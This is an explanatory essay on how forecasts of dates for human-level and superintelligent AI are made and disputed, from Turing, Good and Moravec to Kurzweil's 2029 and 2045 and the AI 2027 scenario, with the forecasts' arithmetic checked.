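# How forecasts of dates for human-level and superintelligent AI are made and contested

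## What a forecast of a date says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which machines match people across nearly all intellectual work. People have published such forecasts since 1950. A few of the years are famous outside the field, including 2045, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to transform human life, and 2027, the year in the title of a scenario that a small forecasting group released in April 2025. Companies and governments have started to respond to such dates, and many people object to naming a year at all.

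Forecasters get their dates by extrapolating a trend, collecting the judgement of experts or experienced forecasters, or building a model that combines several inputs.

A forecast that gives only a year carries little information. Two people who both write "2030" may have different kinds of AI in mind, attach different probabilities to that date, or make different assumptions about what governments will do in the meantime. For the same reasons, two people who write "2030" and "2045" may not disagree about anything.

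### The milestones

Forecasts usually give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, but the exact definition varies by forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks the changing dates of fifteen forecasters, excludes manual work and requires that AI be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the fifteen only loosely. Under a lenient enough definition, AGI already exists, as some people now argue.

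The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 scenario, mostly drops the word in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and defines narrower milestones. The first four rows of the table list those milestones, and the last two come from surveys of AI researchers.

| Milestone | Test | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | Coding at an AI company |
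| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | All AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Every task |
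| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation |

The first four milestones run from easiest to hardest. An Automated Coder writes all the code but need not be able to judge which experiments are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI must meet the standard of the top expert in the rest of office work as well as in AI research. The group's working test is whether the system, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The group uses "AGI" loosely for the milestones collectively, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that the word means TED-AI where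 the group charts how its AGI forecasts have changed over the years.

The group's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to do those same jobs better than the best human, by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. On a scale where the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1, the threshold is 3.

The step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain in this order. A system could conceivably do AI research better than anyone and still be poor at some unrelated desk job. The reverse is harder to imagine, since AI research is cognitive work. SAR therefore probably comes first, but nobody knows by how much. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

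HLMI and FAOL are harder to place in the same order. Both are beyond TED-AI, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and because the machines must also be cheaper than people, which TED-AI need not be. Either could come before or after superintelligence, which could exist before robots that can do plumbing. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A date for HLMI is therefore the date when machines could first do the work, even if nobody has bought one, and not a date for mass unemployment.

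### A probability for each year

Careful forecasters do not claim to know the year. They spread probability over many years, and the year in the headline is a summary of that spread. Take an invented forecast from the end of 2026, for some milestone or other:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 13% | 19% |
| 2029 | 11% | 30% |
| 2030 | 9% | 39% |
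| 2031 | 7% | 46% |
| 2032 | 6% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | 100% |

The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. Here it is 2032, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2028. A *percentile* is like the median but with a different threshold. The 10th percentile, the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance, is also 2028, because the running total rises from 6% to 19% during that year. The 90th percentile is after 2060.

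The mode comes four years before the median because the forecast is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today but can be late by any amount, so the earlier half of the probability falls within a few years while the later half spreads over decades, forming a long right tail. Part of this is arithmetic, because a milestone can arrive in 2035 only if it has not arrived in any earlier year. If someone gives it a 10% chance in each year that it has not yet come, the mode is always next year. The median is in the seventh year, because the chance that the milestone has still not arrived after seven years is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

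The most likely year in a forecast, called the mode, can still be unlikely. In the invented forecast the mode is 2028, which gets 13%, and the forecaster gives an 81% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of that year. The mode can also stay the same when the forecaster becomes much more doubtful. If the forecaster cuts the probability of each year up to 2032 by a quarter and moves the 13 percentage points this frees to "after 2060, or never", the mode is still 2028 but the median jumps to 2037.

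Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this one. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. One reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

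### 2027 as a mode

The difference between mode and median caused confusion over the best-known recent forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. On 22 November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when anyone would build AGI, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

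The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median AGI dates, as of April 2025, of 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and moved later during the writing. The team kept the story's original dates, partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly because changing them would have been annoying, as the co-author Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five go more slowly. On a scale of dates, that is the 20th percentile, almost exactly where the mode falls in the invented forecast above.

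The AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025. Despite the note, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old modal year with a new figure based on medians and reported the difference as a delay. Several also mistook Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's, because the group's website displayed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 overstates the delay by a year. The group called the comparison wrong but acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

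A realistic scenario also differs from a forecast of a date in that its writer has to include some unlikely events on purpose, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about risks from AI. If writers pick the most likely event at every step, too little happens in the story. A drastic event with a 3% chance each month will probably not occur in any given month, but it has about a 52% chance of occurring at least once in two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few unlikely events.

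### Forecasts with an "if"

Some forecasts apply only under certain conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future dates would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its earlier dates were inconsistent about this. The group's supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

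The condition pulls the date earlier, and simple arithmetic is enough to see by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody slows AI down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance by 2032 is then

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%.$$

So this person's median is 2032 or earlier under the condition and later than 2032 without it, even though their views have not changed. A conditional forecast can also be tested only if its condition holds. If a treaty halts the largest training runs in 2029, the forecast no longer applies, and the milestone's absence in 2032 does not show that it was wrong.

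In the same group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act decisively; otherwise it would have come in 2030. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the 2040 in the title is not a revision of the earlier 2027. Sarma and colleagues would like to see more conditional forecasts. They think officials have underused forecasts partly because they cannot learn from a plain probability whether a given decision would change it.

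### One survey, two answers

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked random subsets of them about human-level AI in one of two forms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 answers about FAOL gave 2116 for the same probability, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

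Forecasting HLMI before FAOL looks logically backwards. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. If anything, HLMI should come later. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising, and it also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They do not know the cause, but they list some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question first had to think about particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of the obstacles. Some may have pictured physical work for one question and not the other, or read FAOL as a question about adoption despite being instructed otherwise.

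The condition seems unlikely to explain much of the 69-year difference between the medians, because respondents would have to think a very long interruption of science quite probable. The misreading is a more plausible explanation, since experts make it too. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to leave deployment aside.

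*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by AI Impacts, which runs the survey, suggests pooling the two sets of answers into a single forecast, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. The usual practice of quoting only one set is worse, because a writer can accurately cite the same survey for 2047 to make AI researchers' forecasts sound early, or for 2116 to make them sound late.

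## Dates given before 2000

Early forecasters of human-level AI mostly gave a date without showing how they reached it. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec began to calculate dates from the falling price of computing, and by the 1990s several others were doing the same.

### Dates from judgement, 1950 to 1970

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, or around 2000, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. A computer would therefore have to fool at least three interrogators in ten. This is much less than AGI, since a machine could pass and still be unable to do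 most jobs. Turing estimated that a program of about a billion binary digits should be enough, and that sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day could finish one in fifty years, which assumes that they would know what to write.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He did not explain how he arrived at twenty years. The sentence is usually cited from a 1965 book of his, which puts the deadline in 1985. But Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes it from a 1960 text, which moves the deadline to 1980. Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk.

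Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage predicts that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. The doubt is only partly justified, because people have a comparative advantage wherever the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at every job. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do everything, but not that they would do everything more cheaply than people, as HLMI requires. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

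In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is one of the few early forecasts with a probability, and it puts Good's median no later than 2000. Good estimated costs, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but gave no calculation for the date, and described the essay's conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer".

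Good's guesses also moved. Muehlhauser records that in 1959 Good expected a "really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 Good expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The targets differ a little, but the central date moved from about 1979 to 1994, so the goal was about 24 years away in 1970, compared with 20 in 1959.

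Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation has no exact length, but the usual meaning makes this a forecast for the 1990s. Minsky gave no method for the forecast.

A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not genuine. In November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. It quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this when the article came out, wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s still called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach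 also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said it, but the 1967 sentence is much more reliable evidence of what he believed.

Many experts of the period were less optimistic than those whose predictions became famous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever came. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The median respondent therefore expected it between 1992 and 2022.

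### Moravec's calculation

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. Muehlhauser notes that the main collection of old forecasts contains only three that individuals made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power to the point where it matches an estimate of the human brain's.

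Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University on computer vision, and so could compare the retina with programs that do a similar job. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, and processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

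$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching all of it takes

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second.}$$

For Moravec, the date that mattered was when a machine of this power would cost about $1,000, because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Personal computers in 1999 were a millionfold too weak, according to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which uses the same estimate for the brain. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take until 2019 at the late-1990s pace of one a year, until 2029 at the 1980s pace of one every eighteen months, or until 2039 at the earlier pace of one every two years.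 Moravec predicted that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

The date is not very sensitive to the extrapolation from a small piece of nerve tissue to the whole brain, which looks like the weakest step. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the machines need only 3.3 more doublings, which take five years at eighteen months each. Moravec's own estimate rose a hundredfold over 24 years. The table follows Moravec's account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

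| Forecast made | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A million connected chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | $10^{12}$ | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

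The two forecasts from the 1970s depended on a large effort that nobody made. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of number of neurons. He also cut the assumed price of the machine tenfold. His forecast date hardly moved, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

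Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine played chess about as well as Kasparov, using the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called this plausible but had no independent evidence for it, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

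A bigger problem is that the calculation gives a date only for the hardware, and a fast computer without a suitable program is not intelligent. John McCarthy, Moravec's academic adviser, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years. Moravec replied that researchers had always lacked computing power. From 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran on about a million instructions per second, because falling budgets and a growing number of research groups used up the gains from cheaper machines. Once that figure began to double yearly, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles over long distances. This is decent evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding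 AI back, but it does not show that nothing else was missing.

Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive some time after the hardware it needs. *Mind Children* (1988) opens, as Kirkus Reviews quoted it, with the belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which means by 2038. Later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with the necessary power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the date he gave for the hardware. That gap is his judgement, and no calculation supports it.

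### Vinge's range

Building on Moravec's work, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, either as AI or by another route such as linking people closely to computers. Vinge called this event the Singularity because present ways of predicting would fail beyond it. AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for three decades, so Vinge added a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The forecast rested mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so the first such machines would probably run on hardware much more powerful than the brain.

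Critics of the forecast in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay often leave out the range he gave, which runs to 2030. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, counted the forecast as failed in 2023, thirty years after the essay.

Vinge also reported a disagreement about the brain's computing power at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, computers would close the smaller gap by about 2007 and the larger by about 2042. As long as that growth lasts, estimates that differ by a factor of ten million give dates only 35 years apart. Vinge thought that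 if the larger gap was right, the growth might not last, because engineers would need smarter machines to keep designing better chips. The Singularity might then never come.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards and collected from published sources by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

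Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and if a forecaster had given a year with 50% probability, he used that year. He included dates for superintelligence and for slightly less than human-level AI without adjusting them. These rules make very different statements comparable, but they turn Vinge's range into 2017, a year he never named, and count a forecast of superintelligence as a forecast of human-level AI.

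The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years away. These included 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable. They found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a warning about the rest. This comparison is weak because fifteen cases are very few, and because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so only the oldest failed predictions could have had long horizons.

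Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, separating people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

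| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look different, although each is small. People working on AGI give early dates, perhaps because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that work. The table cannot show which group is more accurate. Every group except the "others" still has a cluster of forecasts about twenty years ahead, but this may partly reflect where the collectors looked. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the data came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

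### Predicting within one's own lifetime

Another common suspicion is that forecasters choose dates that let them live to see the event, and perhaps escape death through it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the predicted years matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data. In 2007 *The Maes-Garreau Point*, by the writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, turned the idea into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Only about half of the Singularity forecasts Kelly collected did so, even assuming everyone lives to 100, which gives the law little support.

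Maes's pattern, in which predicted dates fall near the end of the forecaster's life, does not appear in the larger collection. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the idea by age. If forecasters placed AI near the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a sixty-year-old about twenty. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

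Kelly's looser version, that the date merely falls before the forecaster's death, can be explained without wishful thinking. Given a life expectancy of 80, anyone under 55 who expects AI within 25 years will fit it, whatever their reasons for the date. AI Impacts suggests that the stronger pattern could still be real for mind uploading, the subject of Maes's talk, because uploading, unlike human-level AI, would directly save the forecaster from death.

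## How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Moravec looked for the year in which a cheap computer would match one human brain. Ray Kurzweil extended the same kind of extrapolation to all human brains combined and arrived at 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, a period when machine intelligence exceeds today's human total by so much that it transforms human capability. His other famous date, 2029, is when he expects a computer to be able to pass as a person in long conversations. That forecast also depends on an argument about how soon people will understand the brain.

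Kurzweil's earlier dates were less precise. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published in about 2001, he put the Singularity "right before the middle of the 21st century". By the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he had settled on 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

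Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the theory that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of it to design the next. He cares most about the number of calculations per second (cps) that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil sees Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the latest part of a longer trend. Computing had also become cheaper with electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and whenever one technology could not be improved much further, another replaced it.

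The book's mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into equations. $V$ is the computing power that a unit of money buys, $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and $t$ is time:

$$V = c_1 W \qquad\qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

The left-hand equation makes computers better in proportion to what people know. The right-hand one makes knowledge grow faster in proportion to how good the computers are. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the two effects. Together they give $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, whose solution is

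$$W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t},$$

where $W_0$ sets the starting level. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that the world puts into computing, $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$, which start at $c_3$ and grow at the rate $c_4$. Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as computing power:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

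The solution has one exponential inside another, so Kurzweil calls the growth double exponential. The percentage by which knowledge grows each year also grows exponentially. If resources double every ten years, the doubling time of knowledge halves every ten years.

Kurzweil's data for the twentieth century seemed to fit. Computing power doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle, and every year by about 2005. The appendix fits a curve to the historical machines, with $S$ as the cps that $1,000 buys:

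$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{Year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

On this curve, the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

The most questionable assumption is that new knowledge never gets harder to find. Kurzweil thought the equations were conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's benefits. But if the effort each advance takes rises in proportion to what people already know, the right-hand side must be divided by $W$. Then $W$ cancels out, and $dW/dt$ becomes $c_1 c_2 c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. In the long run, knowledge would grow only as fast as spending, which is exponential rather than double exponential. If spending stayed constant, knowledge would grow only linearly.

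Kurzweil's Singularity is the year, 2045, in which a smooth curve crosses a level that he chose. The curve is still finite at that point. The appendix shows that some other growth equations, such as $dW/dt = W^2$, reach infinity at a finite date, but Kurzweil rejects them because matter and energy are limited.

Kurzweil also supports the law with a much longer series of milestones, from the first living cells to modern inventions, in which the gaps keep shrinking. This is poor evidence, much weaker than the prices of actual computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, points out that the chart of these milestones is really a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. A milestone from a million years ago can be followed by a gap of several hundred thousand years, but one from ten years ago can be followed by a gap of at most ten years. Any list that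 covers recent history in more detail than ancient history will therefore seem to accelerate.

### The calculation for 2045

Kurzweil estimated that $10^{16}$ cps would be enough to reproduce what a human brain does, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He rounded the human population up to ten billion, which gives $10^{16} \times 10^{10} = 10^{26}$ cps for all living brains. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. If $1,000 buys $10^{17}$ cps in the early 2030s, a year's spending buys

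$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26} \text{ cps.}$$

Kurzweil calculated that in the early 2030s, each year's new computers would match the computing capacity of all human brains combined. He did not count this as the Singularity because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He repeated the calculation for the mid-2040s, assuming the same spending but a much lower price for computing power.

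| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | $10^{17}$ cps | $10^{26}$ cps |
| World spending in a year | $10^{12}$ dollars | $10^{12}$ dollars |
| Computing power produced in a year | $10^{26}$ cps | $10^{35}$ cps |
| Compared with all living human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

Since spending stays the same, the price of computing has to fall a billionfold between the two columns, which is about 30 doublings of computing per dollar. If the early 2030s means 2031 and the mid-2040s means 2045, those doublings have to happen in 168 months, or one every 5.6 months. That is about twice the fastest pace Kurzweil reported in 2005.

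The gap is smaller if, as Kurzweil thought possible, $1,000 buys as much as $10^{20}$ cps in the early 2030s, with specialised chips and the use of idle machines over the internet. The price of computation would then need to fall only a millionfold by 2045, halving about every eight months, which is close to the pace of the fitted curve. But yearly production in the early 2030s would already be a thousand times the human total. The curve is also still about forty times below $10^{26}$ cps for $1,000 in 2045, and Kurzweil notes in the book's appendix that it does not reach that level until 2049.

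A four-year discrepancy hardly matters in a forecast made forty years ahead. The change in computing prices after 2005 matters more. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that this amount doubles about every sixteen months. (The two figures agree, since 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings, which take eighteen years at that rate, and his price chart ends in 2023.) The curve from 2005 implied a gain of about 220,000 times over those eighteen years, roughly twenty times the actual gain. Returning to the curve by 2026 would have required another 200-fold improvement in three years, but doubling every sixteen months gives less than a fivefold improvement in that time.

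Computing per dollar has therefore kept growing exponentially and rapidly, but by Kurzweil's own figures the growth has not been double exponential. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from about a year, and it got longer instead.

The table shows how much this changes the date. It is based on Kurzweil's figure of $10^{17}$ cps for $1,000 in 2031 and constant spending of $1 trillion a year. The ten-month column uses the pace he expected in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), a billionfold gain in 25 years.

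| Yearly production compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.6 months | Every 10 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2039 | 2044 |
| A million times | 2040 | 2048 | 2058 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2056 | 2071 |

At Moore's pace of two years per doubling, the date in the last row would be about 2091. If the world spent $10 trillion a year instead, the date in the sixteen-month column would come forward by only four to five years. Kurzweil thought that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take $10^{19}$ cps, a thousand times his main figure. Using that higher estimate would delay the date by thirteen years at sixteen months per doubling.

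The choice of row matters as much as the choice of column, and Kurzweil gives very little reason for choosing the last row. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should come at a billion times human intelligence, and why equality in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. It suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something dramatic should already have happened. This seems right, and it makes 2045 a latest date for the transformation. Someone who accepted all of Kurzweil's hardware figures could reasonably expect it ten years earlier.

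AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares all the brains in existence with the computers built in one year, though the natural comparison is with all the computers in existence. Using that total would make the date less than two years earlier. If old machines kept running, the total would be about 1.3 times a year's production at the pace Kurzweil needed, and about 2.5 times at sixteen months per doubling.

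### Why 2029

Kurzweil's argument for 2045 is about hardware, but he accepts that hardware is not enough. His earlier date, 2029, is for human-level intelligence in a single machine, which also requires software. In a 1999 book he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, and he has kept to that date since. The test is a conversation test based on Turing's imitation game.

In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil explained 2029 as the later of two dates, one for hardware and one for software. He expected $1,000 to buy the $10^{16}$ calculations per second of a brain by 2019, and called this part "pretty non-controversial". (The curve in his 2005 appendix had given 2023.) He expected the software to take until 2029 because scientists would need about twenty more years to model and simulate all the regions of the brain. Engineers could then copy the brain's methods into machines,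 which by 2029 would be much faster than necessary.

Kurzweil based his estimate of twenty years on another extrapolation. The resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data were both doubling every year. Scientists had already turned such data into working models of about twenty brain regions, including parts of the auditory and visual systems and the cerebellum, which controls skilled movement. He argued that models follow soon after data, so understanding of the brain must be growing exponentially too.

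But this argument shows measurements of the brain doubling, not the understanding Kurzweil needs. Nobody knows how many doublings of scan data it takes to explain how people reason, or whether any number would be enough. AI Impacts similarly complains that Kurzweil shows software developing fast in some sense but never measures its progress in years, so the software might not be ready in time.

Kurzweil has better evidence, unrelated to brains, that software improves quickly. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. This is a single example from a well-defined branch of mathematics, but it shows that hardware trends can badly understate progress.

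The AI of the 2020s came from training neural networks on huge amounts of data, which did not require a map of the brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits the breakthroughs to new algorithms and "the emergence of big data." The year 2029 now looks far more reasonable than it did to most people in 1999, but AI mostly did not develop the way Kurzweil argued it would.

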